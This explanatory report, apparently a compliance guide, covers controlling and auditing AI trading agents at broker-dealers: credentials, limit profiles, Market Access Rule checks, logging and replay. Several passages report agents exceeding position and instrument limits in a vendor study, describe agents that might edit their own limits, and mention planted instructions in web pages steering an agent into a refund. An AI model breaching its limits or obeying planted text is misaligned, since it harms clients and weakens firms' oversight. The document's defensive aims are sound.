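A company that builds an agent could need to register with the SEC as a broker if it is in the business of effecting securities transactions for other people, or as an investment adviser if it is paid to give advice about securities. Software is not part of either test, so whether the company must register depends on what it does and how it earns its money.

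A general-purpose AI company has a good argument that it is neither a broker nor an investment adviser. It charges for use of its model whatever the customer asks about, and the customer connects the model to a broker. A company that sells a "trading agent" for a monthly fee, picks stocks to suit each customer and sends the orders has a much weaker argument, because it gives personal advice for pay. If it also takes a cut of each trade, it begins to look like a broker. Products built on much the same technology can therefore carry different duties. Coinbase has registered its separate Advisor product with the SEC as an investment adviser, according to Finder, while Coinbase for Agents disclaims giving advice.

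The nearest official guidance is for crypto. The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026) covers websites and apps that turn a user's choices into a blockchain transaction. Staff won't object if the provider doesn't register, as long as it meets a list of conditions. The provider can't solicit particular trades or exercise discretion over the transaction, and it must charge a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the product or venue. The statement doesn't cover providers that give investment advice or take or route orders.

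An agent that decides what to buy would fail several of these conditions. Failing them doesn't prove that its developer must register, because the statement describes only one safe position and general law governs everything else. The statement also has no legal force, excludes ordinary securities and lapses after five years. A broker can still use its conditions to help decide which outside agents to admit. It can ask each provider how it charges, whether it recommends particular securities and whether it has registered, then store the answers in the connection entry.

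### Credentials that show who authorized what

Delegated credentials let a broker distinguish an agent from the customer it acts for, which a shared password does not. The usual method is OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's behalf on another service without learning the user's password.

*Live Trading with Robinhood*, FinAgent Orchestration's documentation for an outside agent platform, describes how a customer links a brokerage account to an agent. The customer clicks a button in the agent's settings, and the platform sends them to Robinhood to sign in and approve access. Robinhood then returns them to the platform, which completes the link only after confirming which of its own users is signed in. This check prevents the platform from attaching one person's brokerage account to another person's agent.

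After approval, the broker issues a token, a string that the agent presents with each request. A well-designed token, or the broker's entry for it, contains the answers to four questions.

| Question | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which customer? | Subject | Customer 48213 |
| Which agent? | Client or actor | Northlake Agent, app 77 |
| For what? | Scope and audience | Read all accounts; trade in the agent account, at this broker only |
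| Until when? | Expiry | December 31, 2026, at 4 p.m. |

An extension to OAuth lets a token name the customer as its subject and the agent as its actor, so the agent no longer appears to be the customer. If the agent passes a task to another agent, the token can list both. The broker should log the token's ID with each order, but never the token itself, because anyone who copied a live token from the log might be able to trade with it.

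The token shows that software holding Northlake's credential sent the order, but not which model or prompt produced it. Anyone who steals a copy of an ordinary token can pass as the agent, so the better designs also require the agent to prove that it holds a secret key. Names can be unreliable too, since some systems let an app register itself and choose its own name. The broker should check who controls app 77 before relying on the name "Northlake".

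Token expiry dates can also mislead, because a token may last 15 minutes while the customer's permission lasts for months. Brokers commonly issue a second token that the agent uses to renew the first. The connection entry should therefore include the dates the customer's permission began and ended, not just the expiry of the last token. It should also include the wording the customer approved, since "Allow trading" is poor evidence that someone knowingly allowed an agent to trade options overnight.

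### Access systems designed for employees

Firms usually grant access by role. A trader gets the trader's permissions, and a manager reviews them once or twice a year. Guda and colleagues found that this worked badly for the agents they deployed in consumer credit. The company had no process for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so agents got general-purpose service accounts with far more access than they needed. Reviewers then found permissions that no job role justified, because the system was designed for human employees with defined duties.

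The evidence comes from one deployment outside trading, but a trading desk could easily make the same mistake. If a firm gives Seller-07 the standard trader role, the system may be able to buy as well as sell, and to trade for clients who never agreed to automated execution. The firm can prevent this by issuing the credential from the ownership entry, limiting it to the system and accounts listed there, and having it expire unless the owner renews it.

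In February 2026, the cybersecurity center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project to test how companies could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to AI agents. Its topics include how to identify an agent, limit what it may do and trace its actions to the person who authorized them. The paper invited comments and set no requirements. Because it builds on existing standards, a broker that already uses OAuth properly is unlikely to have to start again.

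### When the owner leaves

Suppose Helen Marsh, Seller-07's owner, resigns and leaves on Friday, November 13, 2026. The firm closes her login that evening, but Seller-07 has its own login, so it trades as usual on Monday. Tom Baird covers for the permitted five business days, through November 20, but the new head of the desk doesn't arrive until Tuesday, December 1. Seller-07 therefore trades without an owner on November 23, 24, 25, 27 and 30, with the market closed on the 26th for Thanksgiving.

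The firm may see nothing wrong, because Anita Rao is still the supervisor on all five days. Rao can stop the system if it breaks a rule. But if Seller-07 begins selling lawfully and far too fast, nobody is responsible for deciding whether the desk still wants it to run.

The firm can prevent the gap with two checks. First, when human resources records a resignation, software searches the register for that name in every role, including deputy. Marsh might also be the deputy for Fund buyer, which would otherwise lose its deputy without anyone noticing. Then, before each market opens, the order gateway confirms that every system has a current owner and supervisor, and refuses new client instructions for any system missing either. This check runs before the open because stopping Seller-07 halfway through a sale could leave a client with 50,000 unsold shares.

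With these checks, the firm would have known about the problem on the day Marsh resigned. It could have extended Baird's cover in writing, assigned the system to another owner or switched it off until December. The new head should become the owner only after reading the system's purpose and limits, reviewing the last approved version and signing. If that takes until December 3, Baird's extended cover has to last until then.

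Marsh's line stays in the register with an end date, so an order from November 12 can still be traced to the person who owned the system that day. If the firm doesn't discover the five-day gap until January, it should leave those days blank and add a dated note of who was watching the system. Entering Baird's name afterward would make the record false by hiding the lapse in cover.

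## Recording what a system may do and enforcing the limits

A capability and constraint profile is a dated statement of what a system can do and what it is allowed to do. Each profile covers one version of the system, and the firm issues a new profile whenever a limit changes. When Helen Marsh signed off version 3.0 of Seller-07, she accepted its capabilities and limits. If the firm never wrote them down, an examiner looking at a strange order can't tell whether the system broke a limit or made an unusual choice within it.

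### Seller-07's profile

The profile should list what the system's software, login and connections would let it do without any controls, what the firm has approved it to do, and the control that keeps it within that approval. The figures below are illustrative.

| Field | Can do | May do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and side | Buy or sell any US-listed stock | Sell the stock in the client's instruction | Login (side), order gateway (stock) |
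| Venues | Nine venues | Four approved venues | Order gateway |
| Order types | Market, limit and pegged orders | Limit orders only | Order gateway |
| Order size | 1 million shares | 5,000 shares | Order gateway |
| Total exposure | Unlimited | The client's total, and $20 million a day across all clients | Order gateway |
| Message rate | 500 a second | 10 a second | Order gateway |
| Trading hours | 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Order gateway |
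| Tools | News search, quotes, order entry, web browsing | The first three | Tool permissions |
| Data access | Every client's orders | The current client's orders | Database permissions |
| Escalation triggers | Sell at any speed | Alert Anita Rao after 25,000 shares in ten minutes, and send no new orders if she doesn't answer within two | Monitoring software |

If the gateway's check on trading hours failed, Seller-07 could start selling at 4 a.m. The firm can reduce its dependence on such checks by removing abilities the system doesn't need, such as web browsing. This principle is known as least privilege, and FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists it among effective practices for both human and non-human accounts (FINRA, 2025).

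The profile should name the price source for any dollar limit, because the limit depends on which price the firm uses to value an order. The message rate should include changes and cancellations, because a system can burden a venue by constantly repricing one small order. The profile should also record data access, because a system that can read every client's orders could let one client's plans influence another's trades, even if nobody intended it.

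An escalation trigger has to specify who receives the alert, how long they have to answer and what the system does in the meantime. Seller-07's sale of 30,000 shares in ten minutes would have set off the trigger in the table.

Each client's instruction adds its own limits. For the XYZ sale, these were 100,000 shares and a minimum price of $9.90. They change with every sale, so the firm should store them with the instruction, and the gateway should apply whichever limit is tighter.

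### Limits in the prompt and limits outside the model

A gateway that compares each order's price with $9.90 enforces the minimum more reliably than an instruction in Seller-07's prompt. If the prompt said "never sell below $9.90", the model would probably comply nearly every time, but it might misread the instruction, give it too little weight in a long prompt, or follow a conflicting sentence in a document it has retrieved. The gateway's result depends only on the order's price.

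The prompt should still include the limit, because a model given the minimum price can avoid sending orders that the gateway will reject. If the prompt allows 10,000 shares per order and the gateway allows 5,000, the system may repeatedly send orders that are too large. The firm can avoid such conflicts by generating both limits from the profile.

Some limits are hard to enforce outside the model. For example, "Don't sell heavily just before a company announces its results" requires judgment about what counts as heavy. The firm can turn part of this limit into a check, such as having the gateway reject orders above 1,000 shares in the hour before a scheduled announcement. The profile should label whatever remains only in the prompt as "prompt only", so that readers know nothing outside the model enforces it.

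The system must also be unable to change its own limits. A gateway check offers little protection if the agent can edit the file that contains the maximum order size. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that pre-trade checks outside the model eliminated alerts about improper conduct in simulated trading by AI agents, but also reduced some agents' completed trades. They caution that an absence of alerts doesn't prove compliance.

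### What the Market Access Rule requires

US rules already require some limits outside the model. The Market Access Rule applies to trading in stocks, options, exchange-traded funds, debt securities and security-based swaps on an exchange or alternative trading system. It therefore covers an agent that buys corporate bonds on an alternative trading system, but the CAT does not.

When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person can't intervene in time at that speed, so the rule requires the checks to be automatic.

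To limit financial exposure, the firm must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. The SEC expects the firm to base a customer's threshold on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document the decision. Where appropriate, the firm must also set narrower limits, such as one for a single security or sector.

One commenter on the proposed rule asked that firms count only executed trades toward the threshold. The SEC refused, because a fast system can build up a dangerous number of open orders before any of them trade. A firm must count orders when it enters them. It may discount orders that are unlikely to trade, but only if it uses a reasonable model and continually checks the model's accuracy.

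A firm can also divide a customer's threshold among venues. With a $1 million threshold and five venues, it could allow $200,000 at each. If the customer then used less than $200,000 at one venue, the firm couldn't raise the limit at another to make up the difference.

The checks for erroneous prices and sizes can apply to one order at a time or to several over a short period. The SEC describes a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. The total is $4,000 either way, so an exposure limit would not detect the mistake, but a check against the market price would.

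The firm must also block orders that would break rules it has to meet before trading, such as those on trading halts and short sales. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of executions immediately but may check for manipulation later.

#### Who may trade and who may change the limits

The SEC's 2010 rule allows only "persons and accounts" that the firm has approved in advance to use its trading systems. The SEC expects firms to vet users, verify their identities and keep the technology physically secure. The rule doesn't cover how to approve an AI agent. A sensible reading is that the firm should approve both the employee who operates the agent and the agent's own login. If Seller-07 shared a login with the desk's traders, the firm couldn't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the traders too.

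The controls must also be under the firm's "direct and exclusive control". The firm's staff must be able to watch the controls in real time, and only the firm may adjust them. The firm can buy the software from a vendor or use an exchange's tools, provided the supplier is independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. The firm must investigate whether the tools work and can't just rely on the supplier's assurance, even if the supplier is an exchange.

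Under this requirement, if an outside agent platform lets a customer cap each trade at $1,000, the broker can't count that cap as one of its own controls, even though it may protect the customer. The customer can set stricter limits than the broker's but can't replace them. A broker may sign a written contract assigning some regulatory checks to another broker-dealer that knows the ultimate customer better, but it can't assign the financial thresholds and remains responsible for the result.

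"Appropriate broker-dealer personnel" are to make any changes to a threshold. An agent isn't personnel, so a firm shouldn't let its own agents raise their thresholds, even for a good reason. It can let an agent request an increase and have an employee decide. FINRA recommends a process for approving and documenting temporary increases and then restoring the original limit.

At least once a year, the firm must review whether its controls work, following written procedures and documenting the result. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. For the review, FINRA suggests checking whether hard blocks stop orders and keeping a record of the reasons for each setting. Without that evidence, the chief executive has to rely on other people's assurances when signing the certification.

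#### Profile fields the rule already covers

The rule also requires a written description of the firm's controls, its closest requirement to a profile. A firm can reuse much of that description in a profile, but the description covers the controls on a customer or the whole firm rather than the authority of one system.

| Profile field | What the Market Access Rule requires |
|---|---|
| Instruments | A block on securities that the firm or customer may not trade |
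| Venues | Nothing, unless the firm divides a threshold among venues |
| Order types | Compliance with exchange rules on special order types |
| Order size | A limit |
| Total exposure | A threshold for each customer and for the firm, but not for each system |
| Message rate | No specific limit, though checks for duplicates and for size over a short period may help |
| Trading hours | Compliance with trading halts, but no approved hours for a system |
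| Tools | Control of access to the trading system, but not to other tools |
| Data access | No list of what a system may read |
| Escalation triggers | Immediate execution reports to surveillance staff, but no triggers for a system |

The largest gaps are tools and data access, which hardly mattered for the fixed algorithms of 2010. The lack of a threshold for each system is less obvious but could cost a firm more. If a firm has a $50 million capital threshold and ten systems trading its money, one faulty system could use the full $50 million without breaking the rule's limit.

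### Forty orders of $200,000

Suppose Buyer-02, a system that trades the firm's own money, may place orders of up to $250,000 each and have a total exposure of up to $5 million. One morning it misreads a forecast and tries to buy $200,000 of each of 40 stocks. Each order is below the $250,000 limit, but together they come to $8 million. A check for duplicates finds nothing because each order is for a different stock.

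The gateway adds each order to a running total before sending it. Nothing has been sold or cancelled, so the total only rises.

| Order | Total if accepted | $250,000 order limit | $5 million exposure limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | Pass | Pass | Sent |
| 20 | $4,000,000 | Pass | Pass | Sent, with a warning at 80% of the limit |
| 25 | $5,000,000 | Pass | Pass, exactly at the limit | Sent |
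| 26 | $5,200,000 | Pass | Fail | Rejected |
| 27 to 40 | $5,200,000 each time | Pass | Fail | Rejected |

The exposure limit blocks orders 26 through 40, worth $3 million in all. The total stays at $5 million because the gateway doesn't count rejected orders. The warning at order 20 isn't required, but the SEC suggests that firms may want an alert as they approach a threshold.

The result depends on how the firm counts unexecuted orders. If it counted only executed trades, and ten of the orders had traded by the time the last one arrived, the total would be $2 million and all 40 would pass. Discounting unexecuted orders can cause the same problem. If the firm's model counted each one at half its value and none had traded yet, the total would reach only $4 million, so all 40 would pass. If they all then traded, the firm would be $3 million over its limit.

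The gateway must also check the total and add the new order in one step. Otherwise, it could check two $200,000 orders against the same $4.8 million total and approve both, bringing the total to $5.2 million. A firm with several gateways needs either one shared total or a fixed share of the limit for each gateway. Orders from sub-agents should count toward their parent's total, so that a system can't get another $5 million by starting a copy of itself.

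The log for the 26th order should allow someone to repeat the calculation.

| Log field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07.318 |
| System and version | Buyer-02, version 1.4 |
| Order | Buy 4,000 ABC at $50 |
| Price used to value it | The order's own limit price |
| Check that failed | Total exposure, in the profile dated October 1, 2026 |
| Total before and after | $5,000,000 and $5,200,000 |
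| Limit | $5,000,000 |
| Result | Rejected before reaching a market |
| Alert | Sent to the desk's supervisor at 10:42:08 |

A venue has no record of an order it never received, so this log is the firm's main evidence that the control worked. The firm should also log the totals for accepted orders, or nobody can check how the total reached $5 million. The 15 rejections also suggest that Buyer-02 isn't taking its limits into account. If the profile required the gateway to pause a system after three rejections in a minute, Buyer-02 would stop at order 28.

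### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

In May 2022, Citigroup's London broker-dealer had a per-order limit that was far too high and no hard limit on the total. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the resulting error through each control. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

On May 2, a UK bank holiday, a trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of index units. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. To confirm the size, the trader checked a field that multiplied the units by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 instead of 7,684.40, and the field showed −58 million, the number the trader expected.

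The order system then displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. Most were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed all of those with one click. An algorithm began selling what was left in small pieces meant to be spread over the whole day.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
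|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending them. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

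The controls stopped well over 90% of the basket by value, but the remainder was still many times the intended sale. The hard limit on each order was $2 billion, more than 30 times the value of the whole basket the trader meant to sell. The 291 orders that passed the hard blocks averaged about $670 million each, and, as with Buyer-02, most of the danger came from their combined value.

London had a soft block at $100 million on the basket's total, which produced a warning that the system couldn't find the basket's value because market data was missing. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on baskets since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. According to the FCA, the same control in London would have cancelled every order, as would a hard limit based on each stock's average daily trading volume. London applied that volume limit to orders that went straight to market but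 not to those that went through its algorithms.

The missing price could affect an agent's limits in the same way. A control that can't value an order should reject it or use a substitute price. FINRA recommends choosing substitutes in advance, such as the previous day's close. Even an old price would have shown that the basket was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Another control suspended orders in a stock if its price moved too far after they arrived. The firm had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it again until after the error. On the day of the error, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion, and it would have suspended more at 5%. A profile can prevent this kind of neglect by giving every temporary limit an end date, after which the old limit returns unless someone renews the change.

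Alerts did little to help. The trading system sent 284 of them about unusually large orders, but the team that normally monitored them was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate them. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The alerts identified the problem, but they neither required a response nor stopped the selling if no one responded.

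Within two weeks, Citigroup cut the hard limit on each order to $250 million, restored the 5% price limit, and added hard limits on the basket's value and on volume.

#### When the written limits are wrong

The PRA also found that Citigroup's list of controls didn't match its systems. An outside review in 2022 found that the firm's annual check had missed an incorrect entry for the maximum open order size in one system. Some controls had different names in the list and in the software, and the list omitted the order system's volume and price controls.

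A profile can easily develop the same faults if staff copy limits into it by hand. The firm should instead generate the profile from the gateway's live settings, or have software compare the two every morning. If the profile gives a limit of 5,000 shares and the gateway is using 50,000, the firm should resolve the difference before the system trades. The profile may be wrong, so resetting the gateway to 5,000 could be a mistake.

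Citigroup had also tested its systems separately, without following an order through all of them. Such tests can show that each control works but miss the gaps between controls. To test an agent, a firm could send an oversized instruction through a test version of the whole chain, from the prompt to the gateway, and check which control stops it.

A limit can also cause trouble when it blocks only part of a trade. In May 2018, a client asked the same firm to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. Both orders exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected them. Staff split the purchase in two and sent it again, but didn't notice in time that the sale had been rejected. Only the first part of the purchase reached the closing auction, where the firm bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, pushed up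 the price and lost $2.7 million. For orders that belong together, the profile should state whether blocking one also blocks the other.

### How well four agents kept to their limits

There is little public evidence on how reliably AI agents keep to trading limits. One source is *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah et al., October 2026), a study by the company Hygentra of its own agents. It examined 2,627 positions that four agents opened and closed between February 12 and August 27. The agents traded contracts on cryptocurrencies and a few commodities. About 82% of the positions were simulated against live prices, and the rest involved real orders on Hyperliquid, a crypto trading venue.

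Each agent had its own strategy. For every position, the model chose what to trade, the direction, the price at which to take a profit, and the price at which to cut a loss, called the stop. Separate software placed the trades and closed positions when the price reached either level. Each agent was supposed to have no more than five positions open in a run.

Measured by size, 97.5% of losses fell within the stops set at the start, and only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the planned amount. The agents didn't widen their stops or trade more often after a loss, as people often do. The one agent that lost money overall kept to its stops about as well as the others.

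The position limit is more informative because it failed for a long time. In 23 of 24 runs, the agent never had more than five positions open, but in the other it reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days. Naja and colleagues still describe the limit as enforced rather than merely intended. This description is hard to accept because a working check outside the model would have rejected the sixth position on the first day.

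The record contains two other failures. The agents had a list of 12 permitted instruments, but 165 positions, about 6% of the total, were in two cryptocurrencies that weren't on it. A gateway with the same list would have blocked all of them. For 13 days in August, a settings change during a move to new infrastructure disabled the software that carried out the stops. The agents hadn't caused this, but their declared stops offered no protection during that time. A profile should therefore show when a control was running as well as its limit.

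The 97.5% figure mostly measures the software around the agents, since that software closed the losing positions. It provides little evidence about whether a model would obey a limit that nothing else enforced. The figures also come from one company with a product to sell and cover six and a half months in markets that differ from the US stock market. About 89% of the records lack the position size, so nobody could use them to test an exposure limit like Buyer-02's.

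### Proving that an order complies

A more ambitious approach is to require a mathematical proof that each order complies with the firm's limits. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes doing this with Lean 4, a programming language whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks proofs.

A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as "do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Harmonic's AI model Aristotle translates the rule into Lean. When the agent proposes an order, separate software collects the order's terms and the firm's current available capital, then turns them into a statement that the order obeys the rule. The order goes out only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof of that statement. Otherwise, the software blocks the order and logs the reason.

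With $10 million of capital, the limit would be $1 million. The kernel could verify that an order for $900,000 complies, but no valid proof would exist for a $1.1 million order, however persuasive the agent's reasoning was.

Rashie argues that this design directly satisfies the Market Access Rule and that using a second AI model as a filter would not, because a filter that blocks 99.9% of bad orders could still miss one, leaving the firm without exclusive control. But exclusive control concerns who can adjust the controls, not whether they ever fail. The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", which is a lower standard than certainty. A fixed check is still better than an AI filter for a numerical limit, because it is cheaper and easier to test.

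The proposal includes code and a demonstration but no results from trading. Its figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access computer systems. Checking a trading limit might be about as fast, but the firm would also need time to fetch up-to-date totals.

A proof also can't show that the Lean version means what the compliance officer meant. "Available daily capital" could refer to the amount at the start of the day or the amount left after open orders, and Lean would accept valid proofs based on either definition. Rashie recognizes translation as the design's main weakness and suggests a fixed table of terms, followed by a trial period in which staff compare the software's decisions with their own. Someone who understands both the policy and Lean would still have to read the translation.

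A proof also cannot supply a missing rule or correct a false input. Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on a basket's total value, so there was no such limit for a proof to cover. Even with a $4 billion limit, a check that used the faulty index price would have valued the basket at −$58 million. Because that is below the limit, a proof that the basket passed the check would have been correct.

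Ordinary code can check a simple limit as well as Lean can. Lean would be more useful for proving properties of the gateway itself, such as that no sequence of accepted orders can take Buyer-02's total above $5 million. Amazon similarly uses Lean to verify the main components of Cedar. The firm would need a new proof only when the gateway's code changed, and the proof would cover mistakes that are hard to find by testing, such as two orders passing the check at the same moment.

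## Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

Seller-07's profile shows that the system had permission to sell 1,500 shares of XYZ at 11:03. To find out why it sent the order after selling more slowly earlier that morning, an examiner needs a log of the information the system received and each step it took.

### What to log between the instruction and the order

A firm can log every step and still be unable to reconstruct a decision. In the consumer-credit system that Guda and colleagues describe, the agents' tools kept logs that were good enough for debugging, but an auditor who started from a customer's case couldn't trace the tool calls behind the decision. The team then added the case's identifier to every tool call so that auditors could reconstruct any case, but this meant changing and retesting every tool. A trading firm can avoid this work by recording the same fields for every event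 from the start.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Case ID | C-551 | Joins everything done under one client instruction |
| Decision ID | D-20417 | Joins the inputs, output and orders of one decision |
| Sequence number | 417 | Reveals a missing event in the case |
| Time | 11:00:09.412 | Puts events in order, if the firm's clocks agree |
| System, version and copy | Seller-07, 3.2, copy 1 | Leads to the register and the owner |
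| Profile | Profile 9 | Leads to the limits in force at the time |
| Order ID | Blank until an order exists | Joins the event to the memorandum and the CAT |
| Event type | Model output | Lets staff search for one kind of event |
| Input events | 413 to 416 | Shows what information went into this step |
| Content | The text or values, or a link to a stored file | Holds the evidence |
| Hashes | Of this entry and the previous one | Reveal later changes |

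The firm needs the decision ID because the events that explain an order happen before the order has its own ID. One decision can also lead to many orders. If Seller-07 sold its 30,000 shares in equal pieces of 1,500, its decision at eleven o'clock produced 20 orders, and the firm needs to store the evidence for them only once.

The next table follows the 11:03 order through the log. The gaps in the numbering are other events in the same sale.

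| No. | Time | Event | What the firm stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:12:04 | Instruction | The fund's request to sell 100,000 XYZ by the close, for at least $9.90 |
| 412 | 11:00:01 | Tool call | A news search for "XYZ suppliers" |
| 413 | 11:00:02 | Retrieved document | The full report, its source and its publication time of 10:52 |
| 414 | 11:00:02 | Market data | Best bid $9.98, best offer $9.99, both 40 milliseconds old |
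| 415 | 11:00:02 | Position | 77,000 shares left to sell, and any resting orders |
| 416 | 11:00:03 | Model request | The exact text and settings sent to the model |
| 417 | 11:00:09 | Model output | A forecast of a lower price and a plan to sell 30,000 shares in ten minutes |
| 455 | 11:03:00 | Limit checks | Each limit, the value tested and the result |
| 456 | 11:03:00 | Order sent | Sell 1,500 XYZ at $9.97, with the venue and order ID |
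| 461 | 11:04:10 | Change | Price lowered to $9.95, and the version that lowered it |

The age of the market data is easy to leave out, but it could explain a bad order by itself if the price was 40 seconds old instead of an unremarkable 40 milliseconds. Tool calls and their results need separate entries, with the call logged before the tool runs. Then, if the tool crashes, the log contains a call without a result, which is easier to investigate than a gap.

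The recorded model request has to be the exact text the model received, which may differ from what the firm meant to send. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent reads a large web page, its software shortens the conversation to make room, and the shortened version omits one of the user's constraints. If Seller-07 lost the fund's $9.90 minimum this way, the gateway would still block a sale below that price. But without the exact request, it would look to an examiner as if the model had ignored an instruction it never received. The paper also suggests recording the source of each piece of text, since a web page can contain instructions planted for the agent.

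Logs can also misreport what a model was sent and what it answered. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents on made-up financial tasks. When the surrounding software couldn't read a model's answer, it filled in a default decision, and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from real answers. For some models, the logs also showed a randomness setting of zero even though the requests had omitted it. A trading log should therefore contain separate fields for the settings actually sent, the model's raw answer and the software's interpretation of that answer.

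### Three levels of reconstruction

An examiner needs only the log to establish what happened. Reading the events in order shows that Seller-07 retrieved a report, changed its plan and sent orders that passed the checks. This answers many questions, including whether the system exceeded its authority and whether its prices were out of date.

**Replaying the same inputs** can mean two things. In a playback, software reruns the system's code but supplies the model's stored answers instead of calling the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which the software hashes each request to a model and returns the stored answer whose request has the same hash. A playback is a good test of the code around the model. For example, if the model's answer was to sell 1,500 shares and a fault in that code changed the number to 15,000, the playback would reproduce the fault.

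*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for a reliable playback:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
- The code around the model always does the same thing with the same inputs.
- The log contains every model answer, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The software checks that a request matches the original, at the same point in the run, before returning the stored answer.

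Even then, a playback doesn't reproduce network delays or the exact timing of events, so it can't show whether Seller-07 would have sold at a better price if its quotes had arrived sooner.

The other kind of replay is a rerun, in which the firm queries the model again. Khatchadourian separates live reruns, which call the real tools, from controlled ones, which use frozen data. If the firm reran the XYZ sale live in December, the model would retrieve December's news and prices, so the rerun would reveal little about the original decision. A controlled rerun would use the stored report and quotes. If the model then runs a search it didn't run the first time, the log has no result to return. The firm needs a rule for this, and the simplest is to stop the rerun and mark it as diverged.

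**Explaining why** a system made a decision means finding out what would have changed it. The last step before the harm is often not the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The refund call only carried out the earlier decision. Asking another language model to identify the step that caused the harm from the log works badly. Shah reports that the best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14%.

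Shah's method is to rerun the agent from a given step many times and measure how often the outcome changes. A firm can also replace one of the agent's inputs before rerunning it. For the XYZ sale, the firm could run the eleven o'clock decision 100 times with the supplier report and 100 times without it. If Seller-07 speeds up in 82 runs with the report and 9 without, the report made a large difference. If the counts are 82 and 78, the report probably made little difference, even if it appears as the reason in the model's explanation.

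Two causes can also work together. Suppose Seller-07 speeds up only when it has both a bad report and more than 70,000 shares left to sell. Removing either condition prevents the fast sale, so each appears to be fully responsible. Shah tests combinations of causes and splits the credit among them. In an artificial case where two steps were equally responsible, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total of 0.91.

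This evidence comes from artificial cases with known answers and from simulated tools, so accuracy may not be the same in a live market. Trading adds another problem because the recorded prices already include the effect of the system's own sales. After the first few minutes, a rerun that sells more slowly will still use prices produced by the original, faster selling.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

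A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually draws one at random. Developers long reduced this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Some current models no longer offer this setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed it from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include it now fail.

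A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), explains that a provider processes requests from many customers in batches, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. Seller-07's answer could therefore depend slightly on how busy the provider was.

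These differences are tiny, and most have no effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several models and types of chip and found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. An examiner's rerun will therefore probably match the original decision if keeping to the schedule had a probability near 1, but it could easily go the other way if "sell now" and "wait" were almost equally likely. This is inconvenient for the examiner because people tend to dispute close calls like these.

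A rerun can also reach the same decision by a different route. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran three times on 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases on July 23, 2026. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, including each call's inputs and results. The lowest possible figure with three runs is 33%, so the routes varied a great deal.

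In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and made the same decision in all three runs. In two runs, its search found an entry that summarized 50 earlier cases. In the other run, it worded the search slightly differently and found no history. An examiner who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

The number of reruns also matters. If a system makes one choice 90% of the time and another 10%, three reruns will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will do so only 43% of the time. Three matching reruns are therefore weak evidence that a system always behaves the same way.

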